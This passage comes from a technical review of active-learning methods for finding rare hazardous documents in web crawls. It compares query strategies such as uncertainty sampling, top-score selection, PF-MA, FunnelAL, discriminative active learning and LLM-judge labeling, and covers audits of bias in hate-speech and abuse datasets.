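| SEALS, highest scores | 81% | 0.59 | 876 s |
| SEALS, least certain | 30% | 0.60 | 862 s |
| AnchorAL | 36% | 0.45 | 837 s |
| PF-MA (whole pool) | 84% | 0.72 | 68 s |
| Uncertainty sampling (whole pool) | 51% | 0.73 | 151 s |
| Random sampling | 0.5% | 0.20 | under 1 s |

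FunnelAL found positives earlier than PF-MA, but by the end PF-MA had found slightly more, produced a much better classifier and used less computing time. Uncertainty sampling found far fewer positives than FunnelAL but also produced a better classifier. Rostami and Goodwin measured F1 with a separate classifier trained on each method's labels, with random unlabeled images added as negatives. The classifiers trained on FunnelAL's labels had nearly the same recall as those from the two whole-pool methods, so their lower F1 came from false positives. A plausible explanation is that FunnelAL's negatives all came from close to the known positives, so the classifier wasn't trained on the confusing images elsewhere in the pool. Retrieving 2,000 neighbors per positive instead of 512 raised FunnelAL's F1 to 0.65, which fits this explanation. In Lesci and Vlachos's text experiment, however, retrieving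 more neighbors made the classifier worse, so a developer would have to test how many to retrieve.

The timings also show that restricting the candidates is worthwhile when the classifier has to reread the documents' text in each round. Lesci and Vlachos's classifier did this, and scoring the whole pool was impractically slow. A simple linear classifier can score 2 million stored embeddings in only a few seconds, so the whole-pool methods that used one were as fast as FunnelAL or nearly so. Rostami and Goodwin acknowledge that part of FunnelAL's lead over SEALS and AnchorAL comes from how they programmed the methods.

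Starting from a single example is risky. In 3 of the 100 iNaturalist searches with FunnelAL, none of the first positive's 511 nearest neighbors was the right species. After labeling them all, FunnelAL could only pick images at random, and it never found a second positive. Labeling mistakes also hurt performance badly. When Rostami and Goodwin flipped 10% of the labels at random, FunnelAL's F1 on iNaturalist fell from 0.58 to 0.20 and uncertainty sampling's fell from 0.73 to 0.15. A developer who uses a judge to label the retrieved documents should therefore have experts check the early positives, since each one becomes a query for the next round.

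Rostami and Goodwin tested only images. They expect the method to work on text too, because it uses only embeddings. But they note that some text-embedding models give nearly all pairs of texts similar scores, which would make neighbors harder to tell apart. Species are also unusually well-defined categories, whereas a hazardous document may differ from a harmless one on the same subject only in a few details, and an embedding could easily place the two close together.

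### What keywords and embeddings each miss

As the "birth control" example showed, a keyword search misses documents that use other words. Automatic expansion may not find those words either. Wankmüller points out that it might never add the nickname "Sleepy Joe" to a search for "Biden". In the beekeeping example, a search for "grafting" and "larva" would miss a forum post about moving baby bees into little wax cups.

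An embedding search would probably find the forum post, because its meaning is close to that of a queen-rearing guide. It would be more likely to miss a single paragraph about queen rearing in a 300-page farming manual, because one embedding represents the whole manual, which is mostly about crops and cattle. The keyword search would find this paragraph easily. Splitting long documents into passages before embedding them would help, but it would make the index many times larger.

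Embedding searches also have trouble with concepts whose examples are scattered. Coleman and colleagues found that SEALS did well on "monster truck" and "blackberry" but much worse on "electric blue" and "meal", whose images have little else in common. The search couldn't get from one group of positives to the next because positives in different groups were not among each other's nearest neighbors. Examples of hazardous text could be scattered in the same way if the definition is broad enough to cover papers, forum posts and patents.

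Sometimes the positives are close together, but harmless examples are close to them too. In Rostami and Goodwin's experiments, different aircraft models overlapped so much that retrieval alone found 44% of the positives, compared with 84% when the ranking network was added. On birds, retrieval alone found 88%. The network helped because it had learned from the labeled negatives which differences mattered. In a text search, these would be hard negatives, meaning harmless documents that closely resemble hazardous ones. Labeling some of them is useful even though the developer isn't looking for them.

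Lesci and Vlachos point out that AnchorAL works with any measure of similarity, including BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. A developer could run one search with BM25 and another with embeddings, and label a sample from each. Both searches find only documents that resemble the known positives in wording or meaning, so the first examples should include at least one of every kind of hazardous document the developer can think of.

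## Experiments on choosing which documents to label next

After a search has found some positives, the developer trains a first classifier, scores the pool and decides which documents to label next. One common rule is to label the documents with scores near 0.5, and another is to label those with the highest scores. Since the 1990s, experiments have disagreed about which is better, largely because some counted the positives each rule found and others tested the classifier it produced.

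### Three rules applied to ten documents

Uncertainty sampling got its name from Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. If *p* is the classifier's score for a document, the rule picks the documents with the highest values of

1 − |0.5 − *p*|

Another measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

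Entropy is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1, so it ranks documents in the same order as the first formula. With more than two classes, *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all classes, and it can rank documents differently from a rule that uses only the highest class score.

Top-score selection, which Lewis and Gale called relevance sampling, picks the documents with the highest *p*.

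Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, combined the two ideas in a rule called PF-MA. It ranks documents by

1 − |0.5 − *p*| if *p* is at least 0.5, and *p* itself if *p* is below 0.5

Every document that the model classifies as positive gets a value of at least 0.5, and every other document gets a lower value. PF-MA therefore picks predicted positives first, starting with the least certain.

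Suppose a developer wants pages about rearing queen bees and can label three of these ten:

| Page (invented) | Score *p* | Entropy | PF-MA value | About rearing queens? | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen-rearing manual | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.53 | yes | top-score |
| Lightly edited copy of the manual | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.57 | yes | top-score |
| Lecture notes on grafting larvae | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 | yes | top-score |
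| Breeder's diary | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 | yes | PF-MA |
| Forum post about wax cups | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.92 | yes | PF-MA |
| Review of grafting tools | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.98 | no | PF-MA, uncertainty |
| Guide to preventing swarms | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 | no | uncertainty |
| Article on queen pheromones | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.44 | no | uncertainty |
| Honey recipe | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.20 | no | none |
| Train timetable | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | no | none |

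Top-score selection finds three positives, but the classifier already recognized all of them and one is a copy. Uncertainty sampling finds no positives but finds three pages that the classifier could easily mistake for positives. PF-MA finds two positives that the classifier nearly missed and one confusing negative.

Lewis and Gale's own version took half of each batch from documents scored just above 0.5 and half from those just below. Identical documents get the same score and fall on the same side of 0.5, so copies usually can't fill more than half a batch.

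### Why most documents near 0.5 are harmless

Far fewer than half of the documents that score 0.5 are hazardous, because training on an enriched sample inflates the scores. Suppose that 10% of the hazardous documents in the invented crawl and only 0.2% of the harmless ones score between 0.4 and 0.6. That range then contains 10,000 hazardous documents and about 200,000 harmless ones, so less than 5% of the documents in it are hazardous. If 60% of the hazardous documents and 0.02% of the harmless ones score above 0.9, about 75% of the documents in that range are hazardous.

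The harmless documents near 0.5 are mostly hard negatives, because easy ones such as recipes and timetables score close to 0. Labeling hard negatives is most useful once the classifier catches most of the positives, since nearly all its remaining mistakes on a crawl are false positives. The earlier classifier has 90% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and 8% precision on the invented crawl. If new labels reduced its false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision would rise to 47%, whereas raising recall to 95% would only increase precision to about 9%.

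Hard negatives help less at the start, when the developer has too few positives. Random oversampling, which repeats the same positives in the training data, makes the classes more equal but adds no new examples. Wankmüller compared it with active learning on training sets that had similar shares of positives. Active learning had found 300 different positives, which carried much more information about what positives look like.

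Active learning doesn't automatically correct class imbalance. Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021) found in *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification* that several standard strategies picked images in roughly the same class proportions as the pool, and that the imbalance grew from round to round. To correct this, they set a quota for each class and chose uncertain images whose predicted classes filled the quotas. This gives more balanced batches, but their images are less uncertain on average.

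### Finding positives and training a classifier

Lewis and Gale measured classifier quality using 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten categories, each making up between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines. They started every run with three random positives and labeled four more headlines per round, up to 999 in total. Uncertainty sampling beat top-score selection in all ten categories. The average F1 on separate test headlines was 0.45 for uncertainty sampling and 0.25 for top-score selection. For stories about Burma, the figures were 0.65 and 0.20.

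They also reported that random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same F1. This probably overstates the saving. In six categories, the 999 chosen headlines trained a better classifier than all 319,463 did, so the training method must have handled large samples badly. Lewis and Gale thought this was probably because it kept too many words as features. Uncertainty sampling also took a long time to find more positives when the three starting headlines were unrepresentative.

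Twenty years later, Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, reached the opposite conclusion for legal work. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over nearly all its documents on some subject, so reviewers need to find as many of the relevant documents as they can. They simulated eight such reviews, each with 293,549 to 1,118,116 documents, of which 0.25% to 3.92% were relevant. Each review started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search and added 1,000 per round. They measured how many documents a person had to read before finding 75% of the relevant ones.

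Top-score selection required reviewing between 4,000 and 18,000 documents. With uncertainty sampling, the reviewer has to choose when to stop training and then read the remaining documents in order of score. When Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to choose the best stopping point, uncertainty sampling required at most 2,000 more documents than top-score selection, and in two reviews it required the same number. Stopping at the wrong point could greatly increase the number of documents to review. In one review, the total was 7,000 with the best stopping point and 237,000 when training stopped after 2,000 documents. Most of the advantage of top-score selection came from not having to choose when to stop training.

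The legal results are compatible with Lewis and Gale's. Cormack and Grossman noticed informally that uncertainty sampling did better when training stopped well before the end of the review. In their top-score method, the reviewer uses each classifier once, to choose the next batch, and then discards it. A developer building a filter keeps the final classifier and runs it on the whole crawl, so classifier quality matters more, as it did for Lewis and Gale.

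Both strategies performed badly when they started from almost no positives. In the review with a prevalence of 0.25%, a random seed set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones. Each strategy then needed over 600,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with about 6,000 after a keyword search. The seed set can still be small. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version of top-score selection that starts from a short query or a single relevant document.

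### Pretrained classifiers and much rarer positives

*Active Learning for BERT* (Ein-Dor and Halfon, 2020) found that active learning helped a pretrained classifier, especially when the seed set came from keyword queries. According to *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter* (2022), no single strategy stood out in those experiments, and positives made up 10% to 15% of the imbalanced datasets. At 10%, a random sample of 100 documents contains about ten positives, so these tests are weak evidence about a crawl, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

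How the developer trains the classifier can matter more than which documents they choose. Wankmüller used active learning to collect 500 labels for BERT from tweets of which 3% belonged to the target class. Training for 20 passes over the labeled data instead of 3 raised the average F1 by 0.57. The extra passes added little training time, which rose from 26 seconds to 172 with 1,000 tweets.

Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, tested much rarer positives. One task was to find pairs of Quora questions that mean the same thing, and about one pair in 300,000 was positive. The other was to find Wikipedia sentences that answer a question, with a positive rate of one in 53,000. The Quora pool contained 38 billion pairs, so the researchers used embeddings and a nearest-neighbor search to find pairs the model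 was uncertain about without scoring every one.

Earlier researchers had built training sets for both tasks by collecting likely positives and near misses. Models trained on the Quora set reached an F1 of up to 0.80 on test data of the same kind. But on all possible pairs, models trained on these sets had an average precision (precision averaged over the different levels of recall) of at most 2.4% on either task. Training on pairs chosen by uncertainty sampling raised it to 32.5% for Quora and 20.1% for Wikipedia. The higher figures also come from a different kind of BERT model, so the choice of data may not explain the whole improvement.

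The old Quora training set had many hard negatives but lacked ordinary ones, and models trained on it wrongly matched unrelated questions. In the Wikipedia task, a model treated a sentence about the ingredients of amaretto as an answer to a question about gravy. Uncertainty sampling can correct such errors because it picks pairs wherever the current classifier is unsure, including among unrelated texts. A filter developer who takes all the negatives from pages that match hazardous keywords could easily make the same mistake of leaving out ordinary ones.

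Mussmann and colleagues assumed that any pair not marked as a positive was a negative. They checked 100 apparent false positives by hand and found that the assumption was usually right. Correcting for the exceptions raised one model's estimated precision only from 8.2% to 9.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested GALAXY on images, with rare classes making up between 1% and 26% of the pool. Halving the stretch between the labeled groups ten times shortens it about a thousandfold, so GALAXY can reach the positives quickly even if only one in 1,000 images in that stretch is positive. It then labels images on both sides of the boundary. In one test with a rare class of about 7%, GALAXY reached 92% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) with 1,700 labels, while the next-best method needed 2,500. Top-score selection collected more images of the rare classes than most other strategies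 but trained a worse classifier. Zhang and colleagues think the images it picked were not representative enough, because the classifier already had high confidence in its predictions for them.

### What putting positives first adds

Zaher and colleagues tested PF-MA on three image collections in which the average class made up between 0.09% and 1% of the pool. Each search started with one positive and five negatives and labeled ten images per round. Besides F1, they measured coverage. They divided each class into 32 clusters of similar images and counted the share of clusters in which the search had found at least one image. For one collection and one type of embedding, with an average class of 0.1%, the results were:

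| Rule | Coverage, 50 labels | Coverage, 250 labels | F1, 50 labels | F1, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.423 | 0.804 | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| Top-score selection | 0.396 | 0.776 | 0.573 | 0.630 |
| PF-MA | 0.493 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.730 |

PF-MA found more varied positives than the other two rules, and its classifier was almost as good as the one from uncertainty sampling. On two of the three collections, more than 80% of the images in its batches were positives, while uncertainty sampling picked mostly negatives. On the third collection, photographs of plants, coverage improved much less, from 0.678 to 0.684.

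Top-score selection worked well for the smallest classes but fell behind on larger ones, because a large class contains many similar images. Even these larger classes had only several hundred images. Hazardous documents are a tiny share of the hypothetical crawl, but there are 100,000 of them, so top-score selection would probably return many similar documents.

Strategies that try to make the labeled sample resemble the pool did worst. On the collection where the average class made up 1% of the documents, two of them found fewer than 4% of the positives after 250 labels, about the same as random sampling, while uncertainty sampling found 61%.

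The experiments on each goal used very different levels of rarity:

| Test | Material | Prevalence | Best at finding positives | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Gale | headlines | 0.07–0.49% | not reported | uncertainty sampling |
| Cormack and Grossman | legal documents | 0.25–3.92% | top-score selection | uncertainty sampling, from informal observation |
| Ein-Dor and Halfon | text | 10–15% in imbalanced sets | not reported | no clear winner |
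| Mussmann and colleagues | pairs of texts | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 53,000 | not reported | uncertainty sampling, compared with fixed training sets |
| GALAXY, by Zhang and colleagues | images | 1–26% | top-score selection, among others | GALAXY |
| Zaher and colleagues | images | 0.09–1% on average | PF-MA | uncertainty sampling and PF-MA about equal |

A developer with few positives should therefore start with PF-MA or top-score selection, and label more documents near the boundary once new positives start to look alike. FunnelAL makes a similar switch when its batches contain fewer positives. However, the evidence for PF-MA comes only from images. None of the text experiments in the table had classifiers choose among whole web pages where 0.1% or less were positive.

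### When a judge replaces the expert

A cheap judge makes it affordable to label many hard negatives, so a batch with few positives wastes less money. The harder question is which of its labels to trust. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, combined a large pretrained model, which acts as the judge, with an expert. Each round of their method, PriorAL, works as follows:

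1. The judge and the small classifier each give every document a probability for each class.
2. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the judge gives a document a 0.8 probability of being positive and the classifier gives 0.6, the combined probability is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the combined probabilities and multiplies it by the relative size of the class that the judge predicted.
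4. Documents with low values keep the judge's label. An expert labels some of the others, starting with those on which the small classifier is least certain.
5. The small classifier trains on both sets of labels.

The judge was much less accurate on text than on most of the images. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training a small model only on the judge's labels. On a set of everyday images with unequal classes, the small model reached a balanced accuracy of 92% on the pool. On text, where the judge was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the small model reached 43% at sorting questions into six types and 53% at telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, where guessing would get 50%. The judge's labels were also poor for images of tissue samples, where the small model reached 16%.

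PriorAL saved about half the labels on some image tasks, but its advantage on text was small. When an expert labeled a fifth of the questions, PriorAL reached 96.2% on the pool, compared with 95.4% for the best method without a judge. On separate test questions, random sampling and uncertainty sampling both reached about 94%, while top-score selection reached only 76%. The rarest type made up 3.9% of the questions, so random sampling easily found examples. Stronger judges would probably do better than Llama 3.1 8B, but these tests didn't measure by how much.

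PriorAL's third step would work poorly in a filter for hazardous text. Suppose the judge again flags every hazardous document and 1% of the harmless ones. The flagged group is then about 1.1% as large as the unflagged group, so the program multiplies the entropy of every flagged document by 0.011. A flagged document with a combined probability of 50% would count as no more uncertain than an unflagged one with a probability of 0.1%. The program would therefore tend to keep the judge's labels on flagged documents without a check, although about nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

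PriorAL assumes that the judge's labels are least reliable on documents the two models are unsure about. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether this is true, and in most of their tests with wrong labels, they chose which labels to flip at random. The assumption is plausible, because documents that are ambiguous to a small classifier will often be ambiguous to a judge too.

Such errors do the most damage where hazardous documents are scarce. Suppose the judge mislabels 15% of difficult documents. Among 1,000 documents that score near 0.5, of which 50 are hazardous, it would correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 143. More than three quarters of its "hazardous" labels would be wrong, and training on them would teach the classifier to flag hard negatives. Among 1,000 documents that score above 0.9, of which 750 are hazardous, the same error rate would produce about 638 correct flags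 and 38 wrong ones, so about 6% of the "hazardous" labels would be wrong.

The experiments with unreliable labels fit this pattern. In one of Cormack and Grossman's reviews, less than a third of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked relevant really were. Top-score selection still found 75% of the relevant documents after 11,000 of the 1.1 million documents had been reviewed. But this experiment measured how well the method found documents, and the simulated reviewer always gave the same document the same label. On the question-sorting task, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the accuracy of uncertainty sampling from 94% to 87%, while random sampling fell to 79%. Wrong labels did much more harm in Rostami and Goodwin's species search, where positives were far rarer.

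Wrong labels affect GALAXY's halving search differently, because a single one can send it into the wrong half. Finding the boundary in a stretch of a million documents takes about 20 labels. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are correct. At an error rate of 5%, the chance falls to 36%. The last few documents labeled are also the closest to the boundary, where the judge is probably least accurate.

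A developer can limit the damage by having an expert check only the documents near 0.5 that the judge flags. In the example above, the expert would check about 186 of the 1,000 documents, which would take six hours instead of 33. The judge would still label seven or eight hazardous documents as harmless, less than 1% of the documents it didn't flag. If these are all of one kind, such as lecture notes, the classifier will learn to let that kind through.

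## Controlled tests and audits of what the seed set leaves out

A classifier can let every set of lecture notes through and still have a high F1, so most of the experiments described so far would not have revealed the problem. To measure it, a researcher needs a collection in which people have already recorded the subgroup of each positive, and can then leave a subgroup out of the seed set and check whether active learning finds it.

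Silcock and Löwe ran this experiment because it is hard to predict what a keyword search will miss. In their contraception example, the skewed keyword "birth control" looked safer than the obvious alternative, "the pill", which has too many other meanings.

### Leaving out a known subgroup

The experiment used two collections with known subgroups:

| | AG News | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
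| Texts | news articles | social media comments |
| Positives | World and Sports articles | hate speech against a religious group |
| Training documents | 60,606 | 31,587 |
| Share that are positive | 1.00% | 1.34% |
| Positives in the seed set | World only | comments about Muslims only |
| Omitted subgroups | Sports | seven other religious groups |

AG News has equal numbers of articles on each topic, so Silcock and Löwe discarded most of the World and Sports articles to make positives rare. They started with 100 seed documents and added ten batches of 100, so the final classifier trained on 1,100 documents. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model, and it read only the first 100 tokens of each text. Silcock and Löwe repeated every combination 25 times, and all strategies started from the same seed set in each repetition. They also ran controls in which the seed set covered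 every subgroup.

The study compared random sampling with eight query strategies. Least-confidence sampling is ordinary uncertainty sampling. BALD runs the classifier several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and picks the documents on which the runs disagree most. Core-Set ignores the classifier's scores and repeatedly picks the document farthest from anything already labeled. BADGE picks documents that the classifier is uncertain about and that differ from one another. Contrastive active learning picks documents that resemble labeled ones but get different scores. The other three are discriminative active learning and two variants of it.

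Silcock and Löwe separately measured the final classifier's recall on the omitted subgroups and on the subgroup in the seed set. Both measurements are needed because a classifier that simply flags more documents will catch more of every subgroup. If a strategy has corrected the gap, the two recalls should be close.

| Strategy | News: F1 | News: recall, omitted | News: recall, in seed | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: recall, omitted | Hate speech: recall, in seed |
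|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Least confidence | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| BALD | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Core-Set | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| BADGE | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Contrastive | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Discriminative | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
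| Discriminative, balanced v1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Discriminative, balanced v2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

In the news data, leaving Sports articles out of the seed set did little harm. The seed set contained only World articles, but every strategy except random sampling produced a classifier that recognized Sports articles better than World articles. Sports articles are probably easy to recognize once the classifier has seen a few.

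On hate speech, least-confidence sampling found 2% of the omitted subgroups and discriminative active learning found 55%. Only discriminative active learning and its first variant outperformed random sampling. Silcock and Löwe think uncertainty sampling failed in the way Dasgupta described, with the classifier assigning high confidence to wrong labels for the omitted subgroups.

Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Least-confidence sampling picked 69 positives, about 27 of them (39%) from the omitted subgroups. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about eight positives from those subgroups. Yet the classifier trained on random comments had a recall of 17% on the omitted subgroups, against 2% for the one trained with least-confidence sampling. Least-confidence sampling also did badly in the control, where the seed set covered every religion, with a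 recall of 5%. A plausible reason is that its batches were full of hard negatives, which led the classifier to label few comments positive. If so, a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. The recall figures count only comments that the classifier labeled positive, so they don't show whether it ranked the omitted subgroups low or labeled too few comments positive overall.

### How discriminative active learning chooses

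Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, proposed choosing documents that look unlike anything already labeled. Silcock and Löwe's version works as follows:

1. The current classifier turns every document into an embedding.
2. A second, small network, the discriminator, learns from these embeddings to tell labeled documents from unlabeled ones. It gets no information about which documents are positives.
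3. The program picks the five documents that the discriminator most confidently considers unlabeled.
4. The program counts these five as labeled, trains a new discriminator and picks five more, until it has a batch of 100.
5. Experts label the batch, and the classifier trains again.

Step 4 keeps the batch varied, because a document stops looking new once a similar one is in the batch. Training stops when the discriminator classifies 98% of its examples correctly. With longer training, it could memorize which documents are labeled and give every unlabeled document a score near 1.

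An ideal discriminator's score for a document would be the share of similar documents that are unlabeled. Suppose it compares 100 labeled pages with 1,000 unlabeled ones:

| Kind of page (invented counts) | Unlabeled | Labeled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers on rearing queen bees | 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Honey recipes | 300 | 30 | 0.91 |
| Train timetables | 480 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Football reports | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |
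| Forum posts on rearing queen bees | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

Uncertainty sampling would skip the forum posts if the classifier confidently labeled them harmless. Discriminative active learning selects them early. Once five of them are in the batch, the score of the other five drops to 0.5, and the method selects other documents. But it selects the football reports just as early, and a web crawl contains thousands of harmless subjects that nobody has labeled. On the news articles, the method picked 83 positives, compared with 219 for least-confidence sampling, and its F1 was 0.10 lower.

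The two variants use the classifier's predictions to try to avoid this waste. The first takes half of each batch from predicted positives and half from predicted negatives. The second randomly shrinks the larger of these two groups to the size of the smaller, then chooses from the combined pool. On news, where 50% to 60% of the predicted positives were actually positive, the second variant picked 335 positives. On hate speech, only about 10% were actually positive, and both variants recovered less of the omitted subgroups than the original method.

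It isn't clear why the original method worked so well on hate speech. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz designed it to make the labeled set resemble the pool. They argue that it keeps the ratio of labeled to unlabeled examples the same everywhere, whereas Core-Set picks too many examples from sparse regions. But 1,000 comments that resembled this pool would contain about 12 positives, and the method picked 101, of which 94 came from the omitted subgroups. Those 94 were 39% of the pool's positives from these subgroups, found by labeling 3% of the comments. In Zaher and colleagues' image experiments, strategies that aimed for a representative sample did worst.

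Perhaps the seed set had already taught the classifier to place hateful comments about religion in a region of their own, where the only labeled comments were about Muslims. Silcock and Löwe's experiments don't explain the result, or why Core-Set, which also ignores the scores, did no better than random sampling. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz tested their method only on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. A developer should repeat the comparison before depending on the method.

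### Why F1 hid the difference

Random sampling, BADGE, discriminative active learning and its two variants had statistically indistinguishable F1 scores on hate speech, from 0.12 to 0.18, but their recall on the omitted subgroups ranged from 10% to 55%.

The main reason is low precision, which stayed below 0.2 for every strategy. At a precision of 0.1, catching all of the positives instead of 30% of them raises F1 only from 0.15 to 0.18. F1 also counts each subgroup in proportion to its size, so a small subgroup barely affects it. None of these classifiers would be usable as a filter, since more than four out of five of the comments they flagged were not positives.

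Researchers had already seen active learning overlook whole groups with simpler classifiers. According to Silcock and Löwe, Attenberg and Provost observed this within a rare class in *Inactive Learning?* (2011) and warned that overall measures hide it. In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (2009), Tomanek, Laws and colleagues observed the same problem in programs that find names in text. They mixed news sentences that mention people with biomedical sentences that mention tumors, so no sentence contained both. Words in people's names were about nine times rarer than words for tumors.

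One run started from 20 sentences that contained no names of tumors or people. For more than 4,000 labeled words, the learner concentrated on tumors and ignored people's names, while the classifier was highly confident in its wrong answers about people. Eventually the classifier mistook a few people's names for tumors with low confidence. The learner requested labels for those names, and the classifier's F1 on people rose steeply. If the labeling budget had run out earlier, the classifier would have been useless on people despite looking good on tumors.

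Labeling whole sentences instead of single words didn't help with this mixed collection, and the learner missed people's names for almost 30,000 words. Labeling whole sentences did help with a real biomedical collection, where 26% of the sentences that contained the common kind of name also contained the rare kind, so the learner found rare names in sentences it had picked for the common ones. For web pages, the nearest equivalent would be to label other pages from the same site, which would help only if sites mix different kinds of hazardous document.

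Silcock and Löwe's evidence has limits that matter for a filter. The omitted subgroups stayed hidden in only one of their two collections, so the results don't show what kind of task causes the problem. Their hate-speech test set contained only 63 comments from the omitted subgroups, with a single comment for one religion. A real keyword search would probably favor one subgroup instead of excluding all the others. Their simulated labeler also made no mistakes. *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Rostamizadeh and Kagy, 2019) reports that several assumptions behind simulated tests largely failed when people labeled documents for a Thai text-segmentation model.

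### Audits of datasets that people actually built

Silcock and Löwe knew what their seed sets lacked because they had removed it themselves. The gaps in a real dataset are unknown, but an auditor can look for suspicious patterns in its contents and use other text to test classifiers trained on it.

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) audited six datasets of abusive posts. The most widely used one contained 16,165 tweets found by searching for 17 terms that often occur near abuse. A simple classifier trained and tested on this dataset reached an F1 of 0.80, averaged over the abusive and non-abusive classes. This was surprisingly high, because the classifier used only the words in the tweets, and fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word.

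Wiegand and colleagues found that many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse, because the dataset contained hardly any harmless tweets about sport. They tested the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. When they removed 25 such topic words from the dataset, the classifier's F1 fell to 0.75.

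The dataset also came from very few people. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well by recognizing their writing style. A classifier trained on this dataset had an F1 between 0.53 and 0.62 on each of the other five datasets. For two datasets that started from random samples, training on one and testing on the other gave a much higher F1, about 0.85.

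Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing on a dataset from another source, limiting the number of posts per author, and adding random posts that contain the suspicious words. For example, random tweets about football are almost all harmless, so adding them helps the classifier learn that the word "football" isn't a sign of abuse. But adding posts this way only works for words that somebody has noticed.

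Part of the difference between these datasets may have nothing to do with how people sampled them. Wiegand and colleagues compared tweets with Wikipedia discussions and Facebook posts, which differ in many ways. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied two kinds of sampling to the same source. They drew 20,000 posts at random or from posts that contained words for contentious topics, and trained and tested a classifier on each sample:

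| Source | F1 on abusive posts, random sample | F1 on abusive posts, topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Comments on news sites | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Razo and Kübler found that abusive posts were harder to detect in the topic samples, but that the data source made a bigger difference than the sampling. This result is a fair objection to ranking datasets by their F1. It doesn't undermine the football test, because they always tested a classifier on the same kind of sample it was trained on. They didn't measure how well a classifier trained on a topic sample works on ordinary posts.

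These audits are good at finding false positives, because an auditor can collect random football tweets and count how many are wrongly flagged. Missed positives are harder to find because a random sample of tweets contains few abusive ones. Testing on another dataset helps only if it contains kinds of abuse that the first one lacks.

### Remedies that search more widely

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to find hate speech that contains none of the usual hate words. They borrowed a method called pooling from research on search engines:

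1. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier hate-speech datasets, which gave 25 classifiers.
2. Each classifier scored a large random sample of tweets.
3. They kept every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold.
4. They drew tweets at random from those they had kept, and people labeled them.

At first, only the highest-scoring tweets were labeled, but the hate speech found this way was less varied. A lower score threshold adds variety and also brings in more harmless tweets.

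About 14% of the labeled tweets were hateful. To measure variety, Rahman and colleagues calculated what they call relative coverage:

100 × (hateful tweets without a known hate word) / (hateful tweets with one)

The score was 14.6, compared with 10.4 for an earlier dataset that combined keyword search with random sampling. The score is zero by definition for a dataset that contains only keyword matches.

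Finding the tweets was easier than training a classifier to recognize them. The best of three classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained on the new dataset reached an F1 of 0.48 on hateful tweets with hate words and 0.27 on those without. The test set contained only 15 hateful tweets without hate words, and the classifier found four of them.

Pooling can still miss hateful tweets, and relative coverage won't reveal this, because nobody labels a tweet that all 25 classifiers score low. At least four of the five earlier datasets came from keyword searches, so their classifiers probably miss some of the same kinds of hateful tweets. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that pooling depends on earlier datasets. They also tested active learning, which found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labeling half as many tweets. But it selected only from tweets that pooling had already chosen, so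 the test can't show whether it would have found hateful tweets that pooling missed.

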